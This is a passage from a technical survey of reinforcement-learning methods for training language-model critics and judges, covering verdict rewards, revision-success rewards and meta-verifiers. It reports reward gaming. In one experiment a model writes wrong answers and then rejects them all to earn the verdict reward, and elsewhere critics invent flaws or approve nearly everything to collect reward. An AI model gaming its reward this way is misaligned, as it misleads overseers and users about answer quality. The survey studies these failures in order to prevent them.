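Sampled labels produced about 70% of the gain in F1 without any human labeling. However, the resulting critic approved fewer correct solutions to hard problems. On the two olympiad-level sets, its approval rates for correct solutions fell from 77% and 75% after SFT to 68% and 64%. The labeling procedure may be responsible. A 7-billion-parameter model can seldom finish a hard problem reliably from every step, so few correct solutions to hard problems would survive the labeling, and the critic could learn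 that solutions to such problems are usually wrong. This is only a likely explanation, because the two datasets also differ in size and in their questions.

The finished critic also helped with revision. With its critiques, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a policy about ten times the critic's size, improved from 77% to 82% accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Revision corrected 7% of all answers and turned 2% from right to wrong. With critiques from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 76.2%. Yang and colleagues didn't report revisions with the SFT critic, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the verdict reward.

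### Training one model to answer and to criticise

The verdict reward has the same form as the usual reward for a correct answer, so developers can use both to train a single model. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) did this with about 23,000 programming problems. On 80% of them, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of tests the program passed. On the other 20%, the model judged a program written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. Programs counted as correct if they passed more than 80% of their tests. Ruan and colleagues chose this threshold because some correct programs time out, but some faulty programs also pass it.

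Their version of Qwen3-4B reached 59.0% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 56.6% after coding practice alone and 54.2% before training. They used this benchmark to select the best version, so the 2.4-point gain over coding practice alone may be an overestimate. But the model also matched or beat coding practice alone on every other coding benchmark they tried, and scored 52.8% on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 48.8%.

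The average score on the coding benchmarks varied with the proportion of critique tasks in training. It was 45.7% with coding alone, 47.2% with 20% of the problems turned into critique tasks, and 46.2% with half of them. Training on critiques alone gave 44.5%, slightly below the untrained model.

Ruan and colleagues then had the 4-billion-parameter model write ten programs per problem, criticise each one 64 times and submit the one with the most approvals. This was no better than submitting a single program. They suggest that the training improves the model's reasoning while it writes a program but doesn't enable it to judge a finished one. The training data may also have contributed, because the programs in the critique tasks came from another model that solved fewer of the problems than Qwen3-4B did, so Qwen3-4B had little practice with errors like its own.

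In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model both to answer mathematics questions and to critique its own answers. In the first-order rollout, the model samples several answers to each question. They store one right and one wrong answer per question, skipping questions where the answers are all right or all wrong. In the second-order rollout, the model writes several critiques of each stored answer. A right answer receives a reward of 1 and a critique with a right verdict receives 0.7. Each update uses both answers and critiques.

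Yang and colleagues found that, for all five models they tested, training on answers and verdicts together produced better answers than training on answers alone and better verdicts than training on verdicts alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, verdict accuracy was 78.6% after joint training and 73.8% after training on verdicts alone. The comparison used the same questions but did not control for compute, and they acknowledge that joint training converges more slowly.

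Storing equal numbers of right and wrong answers accounted for part of the result. With random answers, most of which were wrong, verdict accuracy was 74.9%. Weighting the rewards to compensate raised it to 77.4%. If 10% of answers are right, the weighted reward is 3.5 for approving a right answer and 0.39 for rejecting a wrong one. A model would then earn an average of 0.35 by either always approving or always rejecting.

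These weights would have no effect in standard GRPO. All critiques in a group concern the same answer, so they share one label and one weight, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The weights matter here because the method groups answers and critiques together before calculating advantages. Yang and colleagues also used unequal rewards to adjust the critic's strictness. A reward of 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct approval made approvals rarer but more reliable, and swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

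In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 145 steps on giving verdicts and then 105 steps on answering. Its average accuracy on mathematics was 79.8%, compared with 76.1% after 250 steps of answering alone, and its average response was about 14,800 tokens instead of 23,400. When they mixed the two tasks equally in the first stage, the mathematics score was almost the same, but the average on other subjects was 75.0% instead of 78.1%.

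This table compares average answer accuracy in the three experiments:

| Training | Critique-Coder (Qwen3-4B, code) | Second-order rollout (Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics) | JudgeRLVR (Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.8 | 41.6 | 74.0 |
| Answers only | 45.7 | 56.7 | 76.1 |
| Verdicts only | 44.5 | 48.3 | 75.9 |
| Both | 47.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |

Training on both answers and verdicts was best each time. Training on verdicts alone was never better than training on answers alone, but the gap was large only for Qwen2.5-7B. This was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and it had the most to learn about answering.

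*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on verdicts and training on answers led to about equal problem-solving accuracy in models that already follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training only to judge its own answers and 38.9% after training only to answer. It used about a quarter as many tokens after the verdict training. Training on answers improved verification less reliably. It changed verdict accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points for three sizes of model, whereas verdict training improved it by 5 to 17 points.

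Training a model on verdicts about its own fresh answers can fail. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only verdicts in their second-order setup, the model began writing wrong answers and rejecting all of them, which earns the reward easily. They interpret this as deliberate, but the model's ability to answer may have decayed, since only the critiques updated the model and no reward went directly to a bad answer. The problem disappeared when the answers came from a fixed set, or when the model was also rewarded for answering correctly. Chen and colleagues used fresh answers and avoided the problem by balancing every batch and dropping questions that the model always got wrong.

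*V1* (2026) also trains one model on both tasks, but shows it two of its answers side by side and has it score each one. The model can then compare the answers directly, though the method requires at least two answers to every question.

### The explanation and the advice

A verdict reward depends only on whether the critique's final verdict is correct. GRPO gives every token in a critique the same advantage, so training makes a false argument more likely when it happens to end in the right verdict. It also makes a correct explanation of the error less likely when the critique then gives the wrong verdict.

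The form of the verdict affects how often bad reasoning is rewarded. A random guess between "right" and "wrong" succeeds half the time. For a solution with eight steps, a random choice among the steps and "no error" succeeds 11% of the time. DeepCritic's reward is therefore harder to get by luck, and it rewards finding the error as well as noticing that there is one.

A critic can also earn the reward by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the one it is judging. This may be one reason training a model to give verdicts also makes it better at solving problems. But a critic that uses this method can reach the right verdict without identifying what went wrong.

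Explanations can still improve as a by-product, since careful checking is a good way to reach the right verdict. Shi and Jin trained Heimdall only on problems whose final answers could be compared, yet human experts found that it detected most of the flaws in a set of difficult proofs.

One of DeepCritic's published critiques shows how a reward for the verdict can miss errors in the explanation. The problem is to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. The rule proposed in step 3 of the solution is that 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ has the same remainder as 2ⁿ⁺². This fails for *n* = 0, because 1 × 2 leaves 2 and 2² leaves 4. The critic accepts step 3 and marks step 4 as wrong. The critique is right that step 4 gives 2⁸ a remainder of 3 instead of 1, but wrong that the step is correct up to 2⁷, for which it gives 4 instead of 3. If the label were step 4, this critique would earn the full reward.

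A critique's advice affects its score even less. The critique "Step 4 is wrong" gets the same score as one that also explains how to repair the step, so a developer who wants useful advice has to reward something else, such as a successful revision.

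## Reinforcement learning from successful revisions

A developer can reward useful advice by having the policy act on it and checking the revision with a program. The critic's reward is then

*R* = 1 if the revision is correct, and 0 otherwise

Training changes only the critic and doesn't require access to the policy's weights, so the policy can be a commercial model that the developer can't retrain. But the policy has to write at least one revision for every critique, so training requires a lot of revisions.

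### Rewards from text overlap

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) used an early version of this reward. It used PPO to train T5-large, a model of about 770 million parameters, to critique answers from GPT-3, which is more than 200 times its size. The reward gave partial credit based on how close GPT-3's revision came to a reference answer.

One task was to sort a list of words alphabetically. The reward was

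1 − (word edits needed to reach the correct list) / (length of the longer list)

If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision leaves out "mug", one insertion fixes it, so the critic's reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For summaries and household plans, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words, word pairs and longer sequences a text shares with the reference. A correct plan in different words scores poorly, so the critic partly learns to steer GPT-3 towards the reference's wording.

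The sorting results show what the reward achieved:

| What GPT-3 revised from | Lists sorted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (first answer) | 63.7% |
| The critic after SFT | 38.9% |
| The fixed instruction "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| The critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| A known correct critique | 75.9% |

The SFT critic was trained on lists with planted errors, which were unlike GPT-3's own errors, and its advice made GPT-3's results much worse. After reinforcement learning, the critic no longer made results worse, but it barely beat a fixed instruction. It did better over several rounds of revision, leading to up to seven more correct lists, while the fixed instruction sometimes made GPT-3 scramble lists that were already sorted.

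This reward does not require a critique to be readable, since any text that makes GPT-3 revise well earns it. Akyürek and colleagues found little sign that the critic drifted away from natural language, perhaps because GPT-3 responds best to ordinary English.

### CTRL's objective and training

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL, for "critic training via reinforcement learning". It gives credit only if the revised program passes every test.

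Write *s*(*c*) for the chance that the policy's revision passes after it reads critique *c*. For a problem *x* and a first program *y*, the critic's expected reward is

Σ_c *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *s*(*c*)

and CTRL maximizes the average of this over all the problems and programs. The policy is fixed, so training can't change *s*(*c*) for any given critique. It can only make critiques with a high *s*(*c*) more likely. Suppose the critic writes one of two critiques, with success rates of 60% and 20%, equally often. Its expected reward is 0.4. If it learns to write the better one 80% of the time, this rises to 0.52.

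Training starts from the SFT critic and uses 18,820 programming problems with four programs each. For each program:

1. The critic writes eight critiques.
2. The policy revises the program once from each critique.
3. A sandbox runs the tests and gives each critique a reward of 1 or 0.
4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the critic.

Two passes over the data take about 1.2 million critiques and as many revisions.

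The verdict affects the critic's reward only through the revision, for example when the critic calls a working program incorrect and the policy then breaks it.

### What CTRL gained

This table gives the percentage of CodeContests problems solved by Qwen2.5-Coder, the policy used in training, and by the stronger GPT-4o.

| Critic | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1 revision | Qwen2.5-Coder, 5 revisions | GPT-4o, 1 revision | GPT-4o, 5 revisions |
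| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (first answer) | 7.88 | 7.88 | 20.61 | 20.61 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 9.21 | 20.24 | 19.52 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 | 20.97 | 20.61 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 | 23.03 | 25.45 |

After one revision, CTRL's trained critic reached 11.76% without access to the test results, the same as critiques written with access to them. The critic was trained only on single revisions, but it kept helping over five revisions, and the damage rate stayed at 0.85%. GPT-4o also improved more with this critic, which was trained from a weaker model, than with its own critiques.

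The extra rounds helped much less on easier problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the policy, four more revisions raised the LiveCodeBench score from 33.21% to 33.39% and lowered the MBPP+ score from 78.84% to 78.68%. After five revisions, GPT-4o still did better on LiveCodeBench with the untrained critic (35.54%) than with the trained one (34.11%).

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy after one revision by 3.40 points over the SFT critic's. Of this gain, 2.18 points came from breaking fewer correct programs and 1.21 from fixing more wrong ones. The reason seems to be that the revision reward undid much of the harshness the critic had learned in SFT. Estimated from the F1 scores for its verdicts, as for the SFT critic, the finished critic approved about 63% of correct programs, up from 37%, and 10% of wrong ones, up from 4%. Macro F1 hardly changed, rising from 68.6 to 69.1.

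### Slower programs

On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of Qwen2.5-Coder's first programs timed out. After one revision, the share rose to 16.61% with CTRL's critiques and fell to 8.93% with GPT-4o's. Xie and colleagues suggest that CTRL leads to more comprehensive programs, which take longer to run.

One of their sample critiques suggests a less flattering explanation. The problem is to count the substrings of a binary string that have at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The policy's program quickly counted the substrings that met each condition and added the two totals, so it counted those that met both conditions twice. For the string "10" and *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The quick repair is to subtract the overlap. The critique mentions the overlap but recommends nested loops that examine every substring. This method is easy to get right but slow, since a string of 10,000 digits has about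 50 million substrings.

A program that times out gets a reward of 0, the same as one that gives a wrong answer. When the first program is wrong, the critic therefore loses no reward by recommending a simple method that may be too slow. CTRL also encourages large rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical code, its revisions had an average similarity of 0.31 to the original programs, compared with 0.48 after self-critique.

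### Why the value network failed

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the value network's predictions were unstable. They think this is because a critique's quality depends on the whole text, so the network couldn't learn which parts led to the reward.

Suppose a critique begins by correctly pointing out that a loop stops one item early. The revision will probably pass if the critique then explains how to extend the loop, but it may fail if the critique instead recommends the wrong data structure. Even once the critique is complete, the outcome is uncertain because it also depends on the revision the policy then writes.

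GRPO needs no such predictions. It doesn't tell the critic which sentence helped either, but it removes one source of error.

PPO can work in easier conditions. Akyürek and colleagues found that PPO did best in their initial experiments, where partial credit made the reward less abrupt. Yao and colleagues used PPO for Retroformer, with a reward model that scored the advice directly.

### Luck in the reward

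Take a good critique that leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and a poor one that does so 20% of the time. With a single revision of each, the poor critique gets the higher reward if it succeeds and the good one fails, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. They tie if both succeed or both fail, with a probability of 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. More revisions per critique make the ranking much more reliable:

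| Revisions of each critique | Good one ranks higher | Tie | Poor one ranks higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 8 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

If the critic writes the two critiques equally often, the variance of a single reward is 0.24. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the critiques and 0.20 from chance in the revision. Chance slows training but doesn't bias it, because over many samples the good critique still receives three times as much reward as the other.

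RefCritic has the policy write eight revisions of every critique and uses the share that are correct as the reward. With eight critiques per answer, that makes 64 revisions. Using one revision for each of 64 different critiques would make the average reward less noisy, with a variance of 0.24/64 = 0.004 compared with (0.04 + 0.20/8)/8 = 0.008, but it would require generating 56 more critiques per answer. RefCritic's two critics wrote about 3,500 and 8,000 tokens per critique by the end of training, so it is sensible to reuse each one. CTRL limits critiques to 768 tokens, so one revision per critique is a reasonable choice there.

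### Cautious critics and aggressive ones

For Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues tested three versions of the revision reward. Write *o*(*y*) = 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *o*(*y*′) for the revision. The first reward is *o*(*y*′), the second is *o*(*y*′) − *o*(*y*), and the third gives most of its credit to repairs:

| First answer → revision | Correct revision: *o*(*y*′) | Improvement: *o*(*y*′) − *o*(*y*) | Correction |
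| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K with each reward. The first two rewards produced cautious critics, whose feedback tended to make the policy keep its first answers, so damage fell but repairs hardly increased. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, which increased repairs but didn't reliably reduce damage. In all three runs, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either right or wrong first answers and less accurate on the other kind.

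A simple model reproduces both habits. Suppose an approval leaves the answer unchanged, while a rejection leads the policy to fix 30% of wrong answers and break 30% of right ones. If an answer has a chance *q* of being wrong, the possible fix adds 0.3*q* to the expected reward for rejecting it. Under the first two rewards, the possible break subtracts 0.3(1 − *q*), so rejection raises the expected reward only if *q* is above 50%. Under the correction reward, breaking a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the possible break subtracts 0.06(1 − *q*) and rejection raises the expected reward whenever *q* is above 17%.

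The policy answered 66% of GSM8K's test questions correctly on the first attempt. A critic that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would assign every answer a *q* of 34%. It would do best by approving every answer under the first two rewards and rejecting every answer under the third.

The first reward is a reasonable target, since its average is exactly the accuracy after revision, but it trains the critic's verdicts indirectly. In the model above, a critic that correctly rejects a wrong answer gets no reward 70% of the time, because the policy fails to repair the answer.

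The algorithm also affects whether the three rewards train the critic differently. If every critique in a group concerns the same answer, the rewards differ only by a shift or a change of scale, and GRPO cancels both. Xi and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO therefore cancels the shift between the first two rewards but keeps the correction reward's factor of 0.2. *ReCrit* (2026) also bases its reward on the four transitions in the table, but it trains the model that revises its answer after feedback instead of a separate critic.

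### Verdicts first, then revisions

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. Stage one uses only the verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT critic. Stage two maximizes

*o*(*y*′) + β₁ × *v* − β₂ × KL

where *v* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and KL measures the drift from the stage-one critic. Both the verdict reward and the penalty are there to keep the critic from losing the judgement it has just learned.

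On MATH, 500 steps of stage one raised the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but raised accuracy after revision only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Stage two also rewarded the critic for successful revisions, and another 500 steps raised accuracy after revision to 48.6% and verdict accuracy to 82.8%.

Xi and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
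| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage two only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage two without the verdict reward and KL penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage two with the improvement reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Stage two with the correction reward | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The fourth row supports the diagnosis best. When stage two rewarded only revisions, verdict accuracy on AQuA fell from 68.2% at the end of stage one to 61.6%. The case for the order of training is weaker, because stage two on its own combines both rewards and came within a point of the full method on MATH with half as many steps.

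Small differences in this table may be due to chance. In another test, on GSM8K, changing β₁ from 0.90 to 0.92 lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7%. (The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix.) Such a small change in β₁ should hardly matter, so a gap of about a point probably reflects variation between training runs. The 2.8-point gap on AQuA between the correct-revision and improvement rewards may also be mostly noise, because the two rewards should differ little.

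A second round of both stages further improved results on MATH. Accuracy after revision rose from 48.6% to 49.5% after stage one and 51.0% after stage two, while verdict accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.5%. There was no comparison with training longer in the first round, so the gains may come from the extra steps rather than from alternating the stages.

The clearest sign of overcautious critics comes from TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and finance questions outside the training data. Xi and colleagues paired several 7-billion-parameter critics with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which answered 21.38% of the questions correctly, so a critic that approved every answer would have a verdict accuracy of 21.38%. Critics trained only on revision success scored 21.38% with PPO and 21.13% with GRPO, so they almost certainly approved nearly every answer. The Critique-RL critic scored 46.63%, still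 below the 79% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

Critique-RL's advantage comes from better advice as well as better verdicts. In a further test on MATH, a program with access to the correct answers decided which responses to revise, so only the critic's advice could affect accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Critique-RL critic brought accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 50.2% for a critic trained with GRPO on revision success alone.

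### Other ways to combine the two rewards

RefCritic independently tests the same idea. Because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues first trained their critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps, then added the revision reward for 300 steps. The table gives the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct policy after revision.

| Training after SFT | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
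| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Adding the revision reward in the second stage raised scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points more than continuing with the verdict reward alone. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward, partly because the policy in this test revised only the answers that the critic had rejected. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger reasoning model, as both policy and critic, the second stage changed the three scores by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1. A policy that reasons well may need little from a critique beyond the verdict that its answer is wrong.

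The two rewards can also interfere with each other. In their second-order rollout experiments, Yang and colleagues added a revision reward to the 0.7 reward for a correct verdict. A correct revision added another 0.7 if the critic had rejected the answer and 0.1 if it had approved it. This improved both answers and verdicts on MATH problems, even with a single revision per critique. But a critic that wrongly rejects a correct answer still receives 0.7 if the revision remains correct, almost as much as the 0.8 for approving it.

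Tang and colleagues avoid this by giving the revision reward only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer. This still favors rejection somewhat. If half of the revisions after a correct rejection succeed, rejecting a wrong answer yields an average reward of 1.5 and approving a right one yields 1, so rejection has the higher expected reward whenever an answer has more than a 40% chance of being wrong. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection in posts with images, combines similar rewards and treats advice that brings no visible improvement as neutral, to discourage unnecessary comments.

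### Revisions that would have succeeded anyway

This reward is less informative when a revision would have succeeded without the critique, and filtering by revision success has the same problem. Comparing critiques of the same answer corrects for much of this during training. If the policy would succeed half the time regardless of the critique, all the critiques receive an average reward of about 0.5, and any differences between them are noise.

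The gain from a second attempt alone matters more when someone judges a finished critic by how much the policy improved. Xi and colleagues also tested their critics on TheoremQA with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the policy. It answered 21.63% of the questions correctly at first and 29.00% after critiques from the critic trained with GRPO on revision success. That critic's verdict accuracy was 21.25%, close to the share of first answers that were correct, so it probably approved almost every answer. If so, most of the improvement must have come from the second attempt itself. The Critique-RL critic had a verdict accuracy of 51.13% but brought the policy to 30.38%, only slightly higher.

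*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* measures this effect directly on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same first answers, which had an average score of 72.33, under different conditions:

| What Qwen3-8B revised from | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
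| The trained critic's critique of this answer | +2.78 |

About a third of the final gain would have come without any critique. The rest depended on the critique matching the answer, since a critique written for a different answer led to worse results than no critique.

### When no program can check the revision

For tasks such as dialogue and summarization, a judge model can compare the revision with the original answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* defines a critique's utility as the share of revisions that the judge prefers to the original answer, counting a tie as half. The policy writes five revisions from each critique. The judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order, because judges can favor whichever answer is shown first.

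Training then makes each critique more or less likely in proportion to

exp(utility / β)

relative to the starting critic. With β = 0.5, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.8 gains a factor of e, or about 2.7, over one with a utility of 0.3. The method calculates all the utilities in advance, so the policy doesn't have to write new revisions during training.

Across five kinds of task, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the first answer 70.8% of the time when LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was the critic, and 81.1% of the time after the critic received this training. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques raised the rate to 72.3%. When policies revised without a critique, the rate was 72.6%, so the untrained critic had not helped.

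A judge that sees only the two answers still can't determine whether the critique caused the improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* therefore also gives its judge the critique. The judge assesses whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that weakness improved, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Training the critic on this score produced the 2.78-point gain in the last table, compared with 2.11 points when training only on whether the revision was better and 1.90 points when training only on the judged quality of the critique.

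## Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a critique that rejects a wrong answer for an invented reason earns as much as one that finds the real error. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every positive integer *n*. The policy writes that *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), that at least one of three consecutive integers is even, and that the product is therefore divisible by 6. The proof is incomplete because it omits the fact that one of the three integers is a multiple of 3.

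The critic writes eight critiques of this proof, and GRPO compares their rewards. Two critiques point out the missing multiple of 3. Three wrongly object that the proof fails at *n* = 1 because the product there, 0, isn't divisible by 6 (0 = 6 × 0). The other three approve the proof.

| Critique | Number | Advantage under the verdict reward | Advantage if the flaw must also be real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
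| Names the missing multiple of 3 | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Invents a problem with 0 | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Approves the proof | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If the reward depends on the verdict alone, inventing a flaw lowers the critic's reward only when the answer is right, because the verdict is then wrong too. If the critic can recognise wrong answers by other signs, such as the difficulty of the problem, it earns no extra reward for finding the real error. This hurts the policy, because revising a proof to fix an invented flaw in the case *n* = 1 leaves the real gap in place.

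### Correct choices with unsound critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in judges that criticise two answers and then choose the better one. In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. The judge would earn the full reward for its choice, even though it wrongly called the second answer factually correct.

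The researchers compared judges' critiques with critiques people wrote for HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between answers. When the judges chose correctly, their critiques were flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. On MATH problems, where a guess is rarely right, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning.

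These rates may be somewhat too high, because a sound critique can give different reasons from the annotator's. As a check, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed, and the comparison with human critiques matched 92% of their labels.

They address this by including the comparison between the judge's critique and the human critique in the reward. GPT-5 mini picks out the core arguments in both critiques and counts the matches. If the human critique has two core arguments and the judge's has three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. With two matches, F1 rises to 0.8. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5, and 0 for a wrong choice regardless of the quality of its critique.

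Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons had a human critique. For the others, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward as a single number from the two answers and the judge's critique. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus only where human critiques existed led to worse results than giving no bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting rewards between the two parts of the data.

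With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% accuracy across seven benchmarks. (The paper lists 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The same judge averaged 61.6% without the bonus and 62.8% when it could also earn the bonus for wrong choices.

The critiques also became more useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote HumanEval programs using critiques from either this judge or one trained on choices alone. It solved 87.2% of the problems with this judge's critiques and 82.3% with the other's. The same judge had selected the programs in both cases, so the difference of eight problems should come from the critiques.

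### Breaking human critiques into points

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the arguments in each human critique separate, because a single similarity score doesn't show the judge which argument it missed. The judge trains on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of which have human critiques. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each critique into a short list of points, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong".

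They use these lists to train a helper called MetaCritic, which has two parts. One part learns to write a list of one to five points from the question and the two answers alone. The other part compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point:

- **Matched:** the critique covers the point fully and correctly.
- **Missing:** the critique leaves the point out or covers only part of it. "Response B is less detailed" misses the point about multiplication.
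- **Incorrect:** the critique contradicts the point, for example by claiming that Response B calculates the result correctly.

With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the critique's score is

2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique that matches two of four points, leaves out one and contradicts one scores 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the contradicted point instead would raise the score to 4/6, or 0.67. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + 0.5 × score for a right one.

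The points let the judge learn from groups where a reward for the choice alone would teach it nothing. If all eight critiques in a group lead to the right choice, their scores still differ. If all eight lead to the wrong choice, the judge revises one of them using the marked list, without being told which answer is better. If the revision makes the right choice, it replaces the original. A revision that scores 0.8, for example, earns a reward of 1.4, which makes the group's mean reward 0.175. Li and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +1.225 and the other seven critiques get −0.175 each. The update trains the judge to write the revised critique without seeing the list.

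The other 48,000 pairs have no human critique to make a list from. MetaCritic writes several lists for each pair and uses each one to score the same eight critiques. A list earns more reward the further it places critiques with the right choice above those with the wrong one. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, when two critiques are both right or both wrong in their choice, a list must also rank them in the same order as the human points do. The part of MetaCritic that marks the points stays fixed throughout.

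The table shows results for a judge built on Gemma3-12B. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks. A critique counts as unsound if GPT-5.5 judges that its core arguments overlap too little with the human critique's.

| Training | Accuracy | Right choices with an unsound critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.10% | not reported |
| Reward for the choice only | 67.44% | not reported |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 67.21% | not reported |
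| EnGRICH | 70.32% | 17.1% |
| EnGRICH without the score in the reward | 68.15% | 25.8% |
| EnGRICH without revisions of failed groups | 69.29% | 19.9% |
| EnGRICH with the list writer frozen after SFT | 66.68% | 23.0% |
| EnGRICH with points used only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.36% | 22.1% |

Including the score in the reward did the most to improve the critiques, but accuracy depended more on continuing to train the part that writes the lists. When Li and colleagues froze that part, the judge did slightly worse than one rewarded only for its choices.

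That dependence is a weakness because, for most of the data, the only training signal for the lists is whether the choice is correct. A list that includes an invented flaw in the worse answer can get the same reward as one with a real flaw, so the original problem may move from the critiques to the lists. The scoring also ignores any claim that isn't about a listed point, so a critique that matches every point and then adds an invented flaw still scores 1.

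The fall in unsound critiques from 25.8% to 17.1% is somewhat reassuring because GPT-5.5's comparison penalises extra arguments. But the test critiques and the human critiques used in training both came from HelpSteer3. In a more independent test, two other models revised answers to mathematics, programming and chat questions. The answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with critiques from judges trained by three other methods. However, each judge also selected the answers to revise, so part of the gain may come from better selection.

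### A second verifier for proofs

A proof can be checked directly for a reported flaw, with no human critique to compare against. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this to train a verifier for competition proofs. Experts first scored model-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the issues it finds and gives its own score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the score reward is

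*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Shao and colleagues saw that the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the issues. They therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second verifier to predict these grades. This meta-verifier judges whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. The first verifier's reward becomes

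*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

where *R*_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade.

Suppose the incomplete proof about *n*³ − *n* has an expert score of 0.5. An analysis that identifies the missing multiple of 3 and gives 0.5 earns 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. One that gives 0.5 because of the supposed problem with 0 should earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplying the factors makes this reward stricter than EnGRICH's, which still gives 1 out of a possible 1.5 for a right choice that matches no points.

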